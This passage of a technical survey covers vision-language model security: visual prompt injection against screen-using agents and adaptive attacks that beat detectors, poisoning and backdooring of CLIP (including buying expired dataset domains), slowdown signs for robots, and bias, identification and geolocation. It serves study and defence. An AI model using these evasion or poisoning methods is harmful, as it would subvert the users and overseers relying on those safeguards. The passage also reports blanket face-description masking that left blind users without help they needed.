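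Measuring only one stage of an attack would be misleading. Of the five models, UI-TARS-1.5, which was built to operate screens, produced the attacker's command most often (in every run) but completed the attack least often (never). It failed largely because it misplaced clicks and repeated actions, so a more skilful model with the same weakness could do real damage. Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters produced the command in 89.2% of runs and completed the attack in 55.8%.

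A low final success rate may also mean that the attack was poor. Han and colleagues counted only browser actions that the agent carried out. By that measure, earlier image attacks averaged at most 17.4% success, while the white-box attack they designed around the agent's whole loop averaged 91.9%.

Checking whether the agent finishes the user's task isn't a reliable test of safety. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, the agent copied the file the attacker wanted and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for.

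The attacker in *AgentHijack* needs access to the target model's weights and precise control over the patch's position. When the researchers moved the patch, it failed in all 96 tests. Optimised images also transfer poorly between VLMs. Readable text is less fragile because any model that can read it may follow it.

### Defences in the prompt, on the screenshot and before the action

The simplest defence adds a warning to the agent's prompt. Cao and colleagues found no reliable benefit from this, as attack success rates fell for some combinations of model and website and rose for others. In-Context Defense instead puts worked examples of cautious behaviour in the prompt.

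Other defences inspect the screenshot before the agent acts on it. WARD is a small VLM trained to recognise malicious pages. SnapGuard, which Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, introduced, needs no VLM. It looks for phrases that ask for an action, such as a request for credentials, and also searches a version of the screenshot with the brightest areas inverted, which can reveal faint text. It then measures how much the page's fine detail varies:

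φ = mean(g²) − (mean(g))²

Here g is how sharply the brightness changes at a pixel, and φ is the variance of g over the page. Du and colleagues observed that attacked pages tend to be unusually smooth. In their examples, φ was about 17,000 for two ordinary pages and below 3,000 for two attacked ones.

SnapGuard caught 66% of attacks and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless images, taking 1.81 seconds per image. GPT-4o, prompted to look for attacks, caught 55% with no false alarms but took 14.5 seconds. SnapGuard's false-alarm rate would be a nuisance in practice. If the errors were independent, an agent that processed 20 harmless screens would have an 85% chance of at least one false alarm.

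An action guard works later, after the agent proposes an action. DeAction, for example, compares each action with the user's task and blocks those that don't fit. It can stop an attack that the screenshot detector missed, as long as the action looks out of place.

### Attackers who know the defence

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) made tests of such defences harder in two ways. Its benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, uses pop-ups that look like ordinary notices and hide the harmful destination in the page's code. It also includes an attacker who knows how the defence works but doesn't have its weights. A language model plays this attacker and uses the defence's responses to revise the pop-up over at most ten rounds.

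The adapted attacks succeeded 91.9% of the time on average against 10 defence configurations for computer use, and 92.0% against 11 for browser use. An attack counted as a success if the agent requested a file, typed anything into a fake login form or granted a permission before the defence intervened. The table shows results for the browser-use agent, which ran on Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters.

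| Defence | Openly malicious pop-ups from VPI-Bench | Ordinary-looking pop-ups | Ordinary-looking pop-ups, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | |
| Warning in the prompt | 35.1% | 89.4% | 96.7% |
| In-Context Defense | 36.3% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| WARD, 2 billion parameters | 0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | 0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | 0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

The rates without defenses differ partly because many VPI-Bench attacks require several steps. The agent tried to follow 98.8% of these attacks but rarely managed to edit or delete a file as instructed. AdaptiveVPI's attacks need only a click or two.

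WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction looked perfect in the older test because its pop-ups openly stated the malicious task. WARD lost nearly all its protection once the wording looked ordinary, even before the attacker adapted. For most defences, the 92% average mainly shows that they don't recognise this kind of page at all, because knowing the defence gained the attacker at most about 7 percentage points.

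SnapGuard is the clearest example of what an adaptive attacker can gain. Nearly all its alarms on the fixed pages came from its smoothness measure, and plain borders in the browser screenshots set off many of them. Smoothness does not depend on where a button leads, so the attacker could change the page's appearance and keep the attack. In computer use, adaptation also raised the attack success rate against DeAction from 60.9% to 88.3%, and against In-Context Defense from 36.9% to 69.8%.

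Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD on their attack pages. It stopped every attack, but it also flagged 38.9% of legitimate notices in computer use and 76.7% in browser use, compared with 1.1% before. The retrained detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general, which would make an agent stop at many genuine login notices. DeAction also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 browser-use runs on harmless pages.

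The adapted pages that had already worked on Qwen3-VL also worked on agents built on two other models, Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B, with average success rates between 83.9% and 94.7%. An attacker could therefore prepare a page on one model and use it against another.

### Permissions and confirmations

None of the defences in AdaptiveVPI limits what the agent is allowed to do, although such limits don't depend on recognising the attack. An agent without access to the user's passwords can't type a real one into a fake form, and an agent confined to an isolated copy of the computer can't delete the original files. Cao and colleagues suggest that operating systems should distinguish an agent's actions from a person's and apply stricter rules to the agent. Liu and colleagues recommend special checks on terminal commands, file copying and changes to settings.

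An agent can also ask the user for approval before taking an action with serious consequences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces, with and without a policy that tells the model when to seek approval. The policy cut unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol from 38.0% to 7.4%, and by GPT-6 Astra from 6.8% to 4.3%. But Astra's rate of leaking data stayed about the same, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The tests relied on ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, so they are only indirect evidence about injection. Asking for approval also helps only if the user can see what is wrong, and a request to approve a login may look normal.

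Anthropic combines a check that inspects incoming material for injected instructions with one that blocks dangerous actions. If each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 1% would pass both. But their misses may not be independent, because an ordinary-looking notice could pass both checks if neither the text nor the click looks suspicious.

### Results in the agent makers' system cards

The AdaptiveVPI results come from fairly small open models, but the largest commercial models have become much harder to divert. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a test from the security firm Gray Swan that collects attacks from public competitions. The attacks cover coding, software tools and screen-based computer use.

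Claude Fable 5.1 followed an injected instruction in 0.1% of cases after one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. GPT-6 Astra's rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each company used about 1,800 attacks, but they may have tested with different safeguards, so small differences between their models would mean little.

Agents remain most vulnerable to prompt injection when they use screens. Against Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding and never with software tools. The gap was much larger for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, it resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test in February 2026, but a single attempt on a screen-based system succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate on that system reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

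A fixed set of attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software failed in all 129 browser scenarios, and that attacks in Gray Swan's test had a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts. Anthropic's September report, which added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, gives a rate of 4.8% for the same model.

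Anthropic warns against relying on fixed tests and also uses an attacker trained on the test scenarios. In coding tasks, this attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Checking incoming material for injections reduced the number of scenarios to 18. These figures are weak evidence about Fable 5.1 itself, because a cybersecurity filter had redirected 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

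### Signs that slow down robots and vehicles

Robots and vehicles that use VLMs have to read signs, so they can't avoid text from strangers. An attacker can cause harm by delaying a robot's decision, even without changing it. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) placed readable text in road scenes, which led models to write very long chains of reasoning before choosing an action. This delays the action because the time a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens it writes.

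Han and colleagues studied an attacker who doesn't know the model's weights or prompt and controls only the text in view. They tested their texts on 3,000 road images and three models. Every text slowed every model, by a factor of up to 6.96. When printed on a physical sign, the text still caused slowdowns of up to 4.74 times.

A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, whose model normally decides in one second, covers about 14 metres in that time. If the decision takes 4.74 times as long, the vehicle covers about 66 metres. The danger depends on what the model controls, since a vehicle with a separate emergency brake could still stop for a pedestrian.

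Limiting the length of the model's reasoning would cap the delay, and the vehicle could slow down whenever the model reaches that limit. But an attacker could still use a sign to make the vehicle slow down without cause.

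## Poisoned image-caption pairs

An attacker can also act before a model is trained, by planting image-caption pairs in the web data it will learn from. CLIP's training treats the text next to a picture as its correct description, and nobody reviews hundreds of millions of pairs by hand. Someone who controls a picture's caption can therefore influence where the encoder places that picture in the shared space.

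The contrastive loss is highest for pairs that don't fit. Suppose a photograph of a dog is captioned "a basketball". The pair has a similarity score of 0.15, while another caption in the batch, about a dog, scores 0.25 with the same photograph. At a scale of 100, the loss for this image is about 10, whereas a pair that CLIP has already learned adds almost nothing. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) points out that training can lower the loss by moving the photograph's embedding towards the caption's or the caption's towards the photograph's. The photograph's embedding is more likely to move, because the word "basketball" also appears in many correctly captioned pairs, while little else in the data determines where this photograph's embedding should be.

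### Three pairs in three million

Targeted poisoning makes a model mislabel one particular image, such as a photograph of a dog, while a backdoor makes it mislabel any image that contains a certain mark, called the trigger. The images planted for a backdoor have only the trigger in common, so the model can lower its loss on all of them by learning to respond to the trigger.

Carlini and Terzis measured both attacks on CLIP models that they trained on captioned web images.

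| Effect | Pairs in the dataset | Planted pairs | Share of the data | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image gets the attacker's label | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| One image gets the attacker's label | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Any image with the trigger gets the attacker's label | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | 50% |

The label was one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so chance would be about 0.1%. In a dataset the size of CLIP's, the same shares would be 400 pairs for the targeted attack and 40,000 for the backdoor. Comparable backdoor attacks on ordinary classifiers had needed to poison about 1% of the data.

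The trigger covered only about 0.5% of each image, but it dominated the embedding. Two unrelated images typically had a cosine similarity of 0.1, which rose to 0.78 when both contained the trigger. The poisoned models were not significantly less accurate on ordinary images, so a standard benchmark wouldn't reveal the backdoor. Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters and worked consistently on one with 30 million.

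For backdoors, the number of planted examples seems to matter more than their share of the data, at least at the dataset sizes tested. With 300 planted pairs, the backdoor was about as strong in a dataset of 3 million pairs as in one of 50,000. With 75, it weakened only once the dataset reached 2 million. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples achieved a success rate above 80%, whether the fine-tuning data had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Targeted poisoning fits this pattern less well, since 15 pairs in the larger dataset succeeded half as often as 3 in the smaller one.

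### Buying the pictures behind old links

An attacker still has to get the pairs into a dataset that people use. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheap way to do this. Public datasets such as LAION-400M, which has about 400 million pairs, are lists of captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses.

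The researchers calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or in COYO-700M, a similar collection. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images at 0.15 cents each. New datasets are vulnerable too, because domains can expire during the months it takes to collect the images. On the day COYO-700M came out, expired domains costing less than $1,000 in total already hosted 0.1% of its images.

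Someone who buys a domain controls its images but not their captions, which stay fixed in the list. To test whether controlling the images is enough, the researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it. The model gave a chosen image the intended wrong label 60% of the time. An attacker can therefore succeed by changing only the images, as long as the list already contains suitable captions.

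The researchers found no sign that anyone had done this. They searched LAION-400M and the older Conceptual Captions dataset for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The only match was a domain whose new owner showed advertisements. But the researchers bought some expired domains and set them to return only error messages. They recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

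A dataset's maintainers can prevent later swaps by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Six datasets adopted this after the researchers contacted them. But harmless resizing or re-encoding also changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would discard about 62% of the available images. It would still accept any pair that was already poisoned when the maintainers collected it.

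### VLMs built on a tampered encoder

A VLM can inherit a backdoor from its image encoder. Liu and Zhang (2025) demonstrated this in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* by directly altering encoders' weights. A developer could get such an encoder by downloading it from an unofficial source.

When an image contained the faint trigger, LLaVA-1.5 described a picture the attacker had chosen 100% of the time, and MiniGPT-4 did so 98% to 99% of the time. On ordinary images, LLaVA's scores fell by only 1.4 points on average. The attacker needs no access to the language model. The encoder Liu and Zhang tested with the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA had the same effect in the 13-billion-parameter version.

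Poisoned captions have a much weaker effect on the features that a VLM uses. Liu and Zhang tried two poisoning attacks on CLIP encoders and measured how closely the features of triggered images resembled those of the attacker's chosen picture. The average similarity rose from 0.232 to 0.265 at most. Directly altering the weights of a larger CLIP encoder raised it from 0.286 to 0.850. Liu and Zhang argue that a caption can't steer the features precisely because it leaves out most of a picture's detail. Another likely reason is that CLIP's loss acts on the class token, whereas LLaVA uses the patch vectors.

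This test was demanding because it required a resemblance to one specific picture. A smaller shift might still make a VLM misname an object, but the success rates for CLIP as a classifier don't show what planted web pairs would do to a VLM.

### Scanning and cleaning a finished encoder

Retraining CLIP from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to check and repair existing models. The scanning method DECREE searches for the smallest change to images that gives them all nearly the same embedding. A small change is usually enough in a backdoored encoder. DECREE treats a score below 0.1 as suspicious, but Liu and Zhang's tampered CLIP encoder scored 0.220 and passed.

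Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, scan CLIP's text encoder for backdoor triggers made of words. Such a trigger draws most of the attention and so makes the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence unusually similar. Across 3,600 models, their method had an F1 score of 89.9%, which counts both missed backdoors and false alarms. It also found features in OpenAI's own CLIP that act like a backdoor although nobody planted them, so it needs an extra step to tell these from deliberate ones.

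Cleaning methods usually fine-tune the model on a small set of trusted pairs. CleanCLIP does this with heavily altered copies of the images and captions, to break the link between the trigger and its label. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, found that this works much less well if the trigger is unlike the alterations. Their own method, PAR, makes no assumption about the trigger. It minimises

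L = L_CLIP − ½ (S_image + S_text)

Here L_CLIP is the ordinary contrastive loss, and each S is the average squared distance between the new embeddings and those of the poisoned model. An S counts only while it is below a set threshold. The subtracted terms push the model away from its poisoned state, and the ordinary loss preserves its accuracy. FARE, the defence against altered pixels, instead keeps the embeddings close to the original encoder's, so it would tend to preserve a backdoor.

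The table shows how often the trigger worked before and after cleaning.

| Trigger | Before | After CleanCLIP | After PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of random noise | 99.2% | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Text over the image | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |

Both methods cost about 4 points of accuracy on ordinary images. PAR used 250,000 clean pairs, while *GARD* (2026) uses 20,000 images. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) locates the backdoor in the model's weights and subtracts it, which takes about a hundredth of the clean data that earlier methods needed. But the defender must know the trigger or be able to reconstruct it.

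Some backdoors survive cleaning. *BadCLIP++* (2026) describes one that still worked more than 96% of the time after each of four cleaning methods, including CleanCLIP. Further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. In *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which studies CLIP models adapted to new tasks, such training lowered the average success rate of backdoors only from 84.4% to 64.6%. A VLM developer who keeps training a downloaded encoder may therefore not remove its backdoor.

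A defender can also check each image for a trigger without changing the model. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers more and more of an image's patches and tracks its embedding. The embedding of an ordinary image changes gradually, while that of a triggered image hardly changes until enough of the trigger is covered, and then jumps. On LLaVA-1.5 with Liu and Zhang's backdoor, this caught 97% of the triggered images but flagged 23.8% of the clean ones. If one image in 1,000 had a trigger, the detector would raise about 245 false alarms for each triggered image it caught.

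*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) repairs the suspicious part of an image instead of rejecting the whole image. This cut average attack success rates from 82–97% to 4–6% without access to the model's weights. The tests covered CLIP classifiers on parts of ImageNet, so they don't show how well the method would protect a VLM.

### Does ordinary filtering already remove the poison?

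Developers rarely train on raw web data, which may limit these attacks. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes the usual filter for LAION and DataComp, a public collection for research on data selection. An existing CLIP model scores how well each image matches its caption, and the filter drops pairs below a threshold. For LAION-400M the threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.3, according to *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024). The dog with the caption "a basketball" would probably fail this test. Developers also remove duplicates, which could eliminate a picture that an attacker has planted many times.

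This is a good argument against crude poisoning, but the filter can still miss poisoned pairs. LAION's maintainers scored the original pictures, so if a domain's new owner later swaps in a different picture, the filter will miss it unless the user scores the pairs again. An attacker can also plant a picture with a caption that fits it. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, tested a backdoor in which every caption already named the target object. With 0.07% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked 95% of the time on a ResNet but only 19% of the time on a Vision Transformer.

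Removing duplicates has limits too. One procedure for DataComp, described in *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), drops a pair only if both its image and its text are duplicates. The images planted for a backdoor differ, so they would not be removed as duplicates of each other. Carlini and Terzis argue that steps like this are meant to remove noise and that an attacker can always get around them.

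The best evidence that filtering can work comes from a filter that Huang, Erfani and colleagues designed for poisoned data. They train a model on the untrusted data and look for images with isolated embeddings. If 0.01% of the pairs are poisoned, a planted image in a random batch of 1,024 has a 0.9999¹⁰²³ ≈ 90% chance of being the only one. Its nearest neighbours are then ordinary images, which are relatively far away. A simple version of the score for an image q is

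score(q) = (1/k) Σ d(q) / d(o)

where d is the distance from an image to its k-th nearest neighbour, and the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o of q. If d is 0.6 for a planted image and 0.3 for each of its neighbours, the score is 2. An image in an evenly filled region scores about 1.

The researchers removed the most isolated 10% of a poisoned Conceptual Captions dataset and retrained the model. The backdoor's success rate fell below 1% for most triggers. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, this filter discards about 1,000 pairs for every poisoned one, but ordinary accuracy barely changed, partly because many of the discarded images were junk, such as notices that a picture was no longer available.

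Detection was less reliable with a Vision Transformer than with a ResNet. A planted image scored higher than a clean one at least 97% of the time with the ResNet, but 71% to 98% of the time with the transformer, depending on the attack. Developers could filter with a ResNet and then train any encoder on the remaining pairs. But the retraining experiment used only about 2.3 million pairs, so it is weak evidence about datasets with billions.

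Other defences have been tested at much higher poisoning rates than an attacker needs. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) tests its detector at 0.5%, and *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) uses 0.5% to 5%. These rates are at least 50 times the 0.01% that was enough for Carlini and Terzis's attack, so the results don't guarantee that either defence would work at that lower rate.

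The isolation filter also found 798 pairs in Conceptual Captions that had similar pictures of a birthday cake and the same caption, though nobody had planted them on purpose. Huang, Erfani and colleagues reconstructed a trigger pattern from a public CLIP model trained on a larger dataset of the same kind. Adding the pattern to ImageNet pictures produced the associated label 98.9% of the time. That figure may overstate the effect of the cake pictures, because optimisation can find misleading patterns in clean models too. But the near-copies had remained in a widely used dataset, where an attacker's pairs could also have gone unnoticed.

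## Inferences about people, identification and location

Models can learn harmful associations from web captions even if no one planted them, and accurate recognition can also do harm. If someone uploads a photograph of a stranger at a bus stop, a model might label the man a criminal because its training data links faces like his with crime, a false and demeaning association. It might guess that he earns very little, which the picture can't support even if the guess is right. Or it might invade his privacy by correctly naming him and the street. These harms need different remedies. Better recognition could reduce the false labels, but it can't supply the missing evidence about his income, and it makes him easier to find.

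### Crime and animal labels for faces

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) tested which faces CLIP matches with demeaning labels. The researchers took 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection balanced by age, gender and race, and had CLIP choose one of 21 labels for each face. Fourteen labels combined a gender with one of FairFace's seven race categories. The researchers added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

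| FairFace category | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Overall, 4.9% of the faces got a non-human label, and the rate for Black faces was almost twice that of the next highest group. Men got crime-related labels more often than women (16.5% versus 9.8%).

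CLIP gave crime-related labels to White faces more often than to faces of any other group, contrary to the usual stereotype. One possible reason is that White faces matched their correct labels poorly, so a wrong label could more easily score highest. In another test on FairFace, CLIP chose the right race label for 58.3% of White faces, compared with 91.3% of the other faces. People probably seldom write "white man" in photo captions, which would weaken the match.

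Agarwal and colleagues then added the label "child". The share of children aged 3 to 9 who got a crime-related or non-human label fell from 35.0% to 4.3%, and the share of those aged 10 to 19 fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. For people in their twenties it barely changed, from 16.3% to 15.0%. The first list had lacked an accurate description of children, as in the case of the apple labelled "iPod". Anyone who builds a classifier from CLIP can make the same mistake. But a better list only hides the association, because CLIP still places some Black faces closer to a word for an animal than to any of 14 labels for people.

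*Evaluating CLIP* also shows that the minimum probability set for displaying a label can affect which labels appear. For portraits of members of the US Congress, the most likely labels at a threshold of 4% included "lawmaker" and "legislator" for both men and women. At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" also appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) tested CLIP with seven offensive labels and only one alternative, "human being". OpenAI's CLIP gave nearly 87% of a set of portraits an offensive label. That figure is hard to interpret because hardly anyone captions a portrait "human being". Comparing two models on the same labels is more informative. A CLIP-type model trained on LAION's 400 million pairs labelled 21.2% of Black women's faces "criminal", while one trained on LAION's 2 billion English pairs labelled 41.3% that way. More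 data of the same kind evidently doesn't weaken the association. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) found that every multilingual CLIP model it tested had stronger crime associations than its English baseline, in every language.

### The neurons and captions behind the labels

OpenAI found some of these associations in single neurons, using the methods that had revealed the Spider-Man neuron. One neuron responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Another links the Middle East with terrorism, and an "immigration" neuron responds to Latin America. A shared neuron alone doesn't prove that CLIP will mislabel anyone, since many neurons contribute to each score, but the FairFace results show the same confusion in CLIP's output. OpenAI expects such associations to remain even after developers fine-tune the model.

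The likely source is the training captions. OpenAI didn't publish CLIP's dataset, so *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) studied a public one. The researchers used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and race of people in almost 200 million image regions, then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. Middle Eastern people appeared with these words about three times as often as their share of the dataset would predict. Men and Black people each appeared with them about one and a half times as often as expected, and White and East Asian people 22% less often. Contrastive training moves the representations of a face and a crime word closer together even if the caption describes the person as a victim or a lawyer.

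Girrbach and colleagues also measured how much of this gets into CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. For each of 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", they calculated the share of women in the pictures whose captions contain the word. They compared that share with the model's own association:

d(c) = (average cosine of c with images of women − average cosine of c with images of men) / standard deviation

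Here c is the word, and the standard deviation is over all the cosines. The share of women explained 57% to 71% of the variation in d between words, depending on the test photographs. This is strong evidence that the captions matter, but only training a model on rebalanced captions could show how much of the bias would disappear. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't White.

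### Guesses that nothing in the picture supports

OpenAI calls an inference ungrounded when the user's image and text don't justify it. Its examples include the questions "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?", asked about a photograph of a person. Whether an inference is ungrounded depends on the picture as well as the question, since a firefighter's uniform is good evidence of a job and an ordinary jumper isn't. Users can't check a guess about someone's character against the picture the way they can check for a hallucinated object.

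Early versions of GPT-4V often produced stereotyped answers when testers asked the model to choose between several options and then explain its choice. When asked to advise a woman in a picture, one version focused on her body weight. OpenAI collected examples from these tests, had people review them, and trained the model to refuse such requests. In OpenAI's internal tests, the trained model refused 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences and most questions about sensitive traits such as age and race. OpenAI called this approach conservative and hoped that later models could answer questions about people in low-risk contexts.

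Refusing requires an output that means "no answer", which some systems lack. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) tested SteerViT, an image encoder that highlights the part of a picture matching a typed phrase. When shown four people who differed only in apparent race, SteerViT selected the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often for words such as "criminal" than for words for occupations. On real photographs the difference was 2.6 points. Four other models, including the VLM Qwen2.5-VL, showed almost no such effect (differences between −1.0 and +0.6 points), so it isn't a general property of models that locate things in pictures.

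SteerViT gives the image's patches scores that add up to 100%, so it has to pick out some part of the image even if no patch fits. CLIP has the same limitation when it applies a softmax to a list of labels. Azizi and colleagues added an output for "none of these" and trained the model to use it. It then refused 99.8% of the sensitive words it had seen in training but only 62% of new ones.

### How VLMs judge the same photograph with a different face

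A model might estimate a higher salary for one person than for another because of a suit or an office rather than a face. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these causes, starting with 48 real photographs of people in six occupations. An image editor produced ten versions of each, covering five races and two genders, with the same clothes, pose and background.

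In one test, researchers showed a VLM two versions of a photograph and asked who appeared to earn more, who appeared more educated, or whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the pictures. They discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused, and some because it changed its answer when the order changed. The table shows how far, on average, the win rates between groups were from an even split. The maximum, 50 points, would mean that one group always won.

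| Model | Income | Education | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 42.3 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5 | 41.8 | 39.3 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | 39.1 | 18.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 38.0 | 24.6 | 29.0 |

For Gemini, a typical income comparison between two groups split about 93% to 7%. The models favoured men on income and women on safety. White men often won the income comparisons, and Black women often lost to nearly every other group.

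These figures show how consistent a preference is, not how large. If a model rates one face very slightly higher every time, that face has a win rate of 100% in a forced choice. A third task, in which the models recommended a salary for a person based on a portrait and a short biography, gives a better idea of practical consequences. Changing only the face could change the recommended salary. The effect was strongest for chief executives, where some models recommended much less for people who weren't White. In other occupations, the racial differences were smaller or reversed. The editing may have slightly changed a person's apparent age or expression, and eight photographs per occupation is a small sample.

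OpenAI's 2023 rules would have required GPT-4V to refuse these questions, but GPT-5 answered often enough for the researchers to compare all ten groups. OpenAI's hope of allowing more answers in low-risk contexts doesn't explain GPT-5's answers, because stereotypes can do harm in judgements about pay and safety.

Models can also refuse questions about some groups more often than others. In *VISTA* (2026), Qwen2-VL refused to answer questions about 50.8% of the people labelled Asian and 35.4% of those labelled Black. Phi-3.5-Vision refused between 49.1% and 64.7%, depending on the group, while GPT-4o mini and the three other models never refused more than 2.2%. A bias test that excludes refusals can miss this unequal treatment.

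### Putting a name to a face

CLIP can recognise some famous people, although nobody trained it to. Agarwal and colleagues gave it photographs of celebrities and a list of names, and it picked the right name 59.2% of the time from 100 names and 43.3% from 1,000. Dedicated face recognition systems did much better. CLIP had learned to match names to faces only from web images and their captions. The researchers expect better models to need fewer pictures of each person, which could make people with only a modest presence online recognisable too.

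OpenAI tested GPT-4V on photographs of celebrities, politicians and its own employees, who represented private individuals. After training, the model refused to identify people more than 98% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 0%. OpenAI's accuracy tests offered five options, so guessing would score about 20%. The 0% therefore mainly reflects refusals and doesn't show that GPT-4V couldn't tell people apart. The information needed to identify them may well remain in the weights, where a jailbreak could reach it.

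The refusals also covered requests to say whether two pictures show the same person, even though answering involves no name. A stalker could use such an answer to link an anonymous profile to a real one.

### Blind users and the masked faces

The blind and low-vision people who tested Be My AI wanted to know what faces looked like, including their own and those of people they met or saw in social media posts. OpenAI acknowledges that sighted people get this information just by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror. One tester wrote about how much it meant to hear descriptions of relatives, some of whom had died.

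The tool described people at first, but OpenAI later began masking faces in the pictures. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reports that users still got descriptions of their surroundings, but no longer of people. According to Biometric Update, OpenAI worried that the model might make inappropriate remarks about someone's gender or emotional state, or invent a name. Deccan Herald reports that the company also didn't want ChatGPT to become a facial recognition machine.

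Redmond says users were extremely upset, argued heatedly in Facebook groups and put much of the blame on Be My Eyes. The organisation responded in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* that it wanted faces included but might not manage this fully in the short term. It promised to work on a solution with OpenAI, blindness organisations and regulators.

By September 2023, OpenAI was designing safeguards as a compromise. They would let Be My AI describe faces without naming anyone, while GPT-4V's general refusals stayed in place. This exception for blind users is based on why they need the description, which a model can't infer from a photograph.

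The compromise has a reasonable basis, since describing a stranger as grey-haired and smiling reveals only what any bystander can see, while a name lets the user look up whatever else is online about that person. But a description is a poor substitute for recognising a friend across a room, as sighted people can. One option would be to compare faces only with photographs of friends who have agreed to it. This would need no database of strangers, though the model would still have to make the kind of comparison that GPT-4V refuses. OpenAI said it hoped to let blind people identify others someday, but left open whether blind users should get special consideration and whether models should name public figures such as Alan Turing.

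### From the right city to the right kilometre

A model that never identifies people from their faces can still help someone find a person by working out where a photograph was taken. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4V generally could not narrow a location further than the city, which made it less useful for finding someone's exact location. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) described a test on 50 private selfies from the internet, in which OpenAI's o3 identified locations far more accurately than people without special expertise.

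*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on larger sets. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right country for 66.4% of 5,000 street-view images, and GPT-6.1 Sol for 57.9%. On 4,536 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, Gemini came within one kilometre for 24.3% and GPT for 17.2%. A circle of that radius covers about three square kilometres, which is too large to identify an address but may be small enough for someone who already knows a little about the person to find them.

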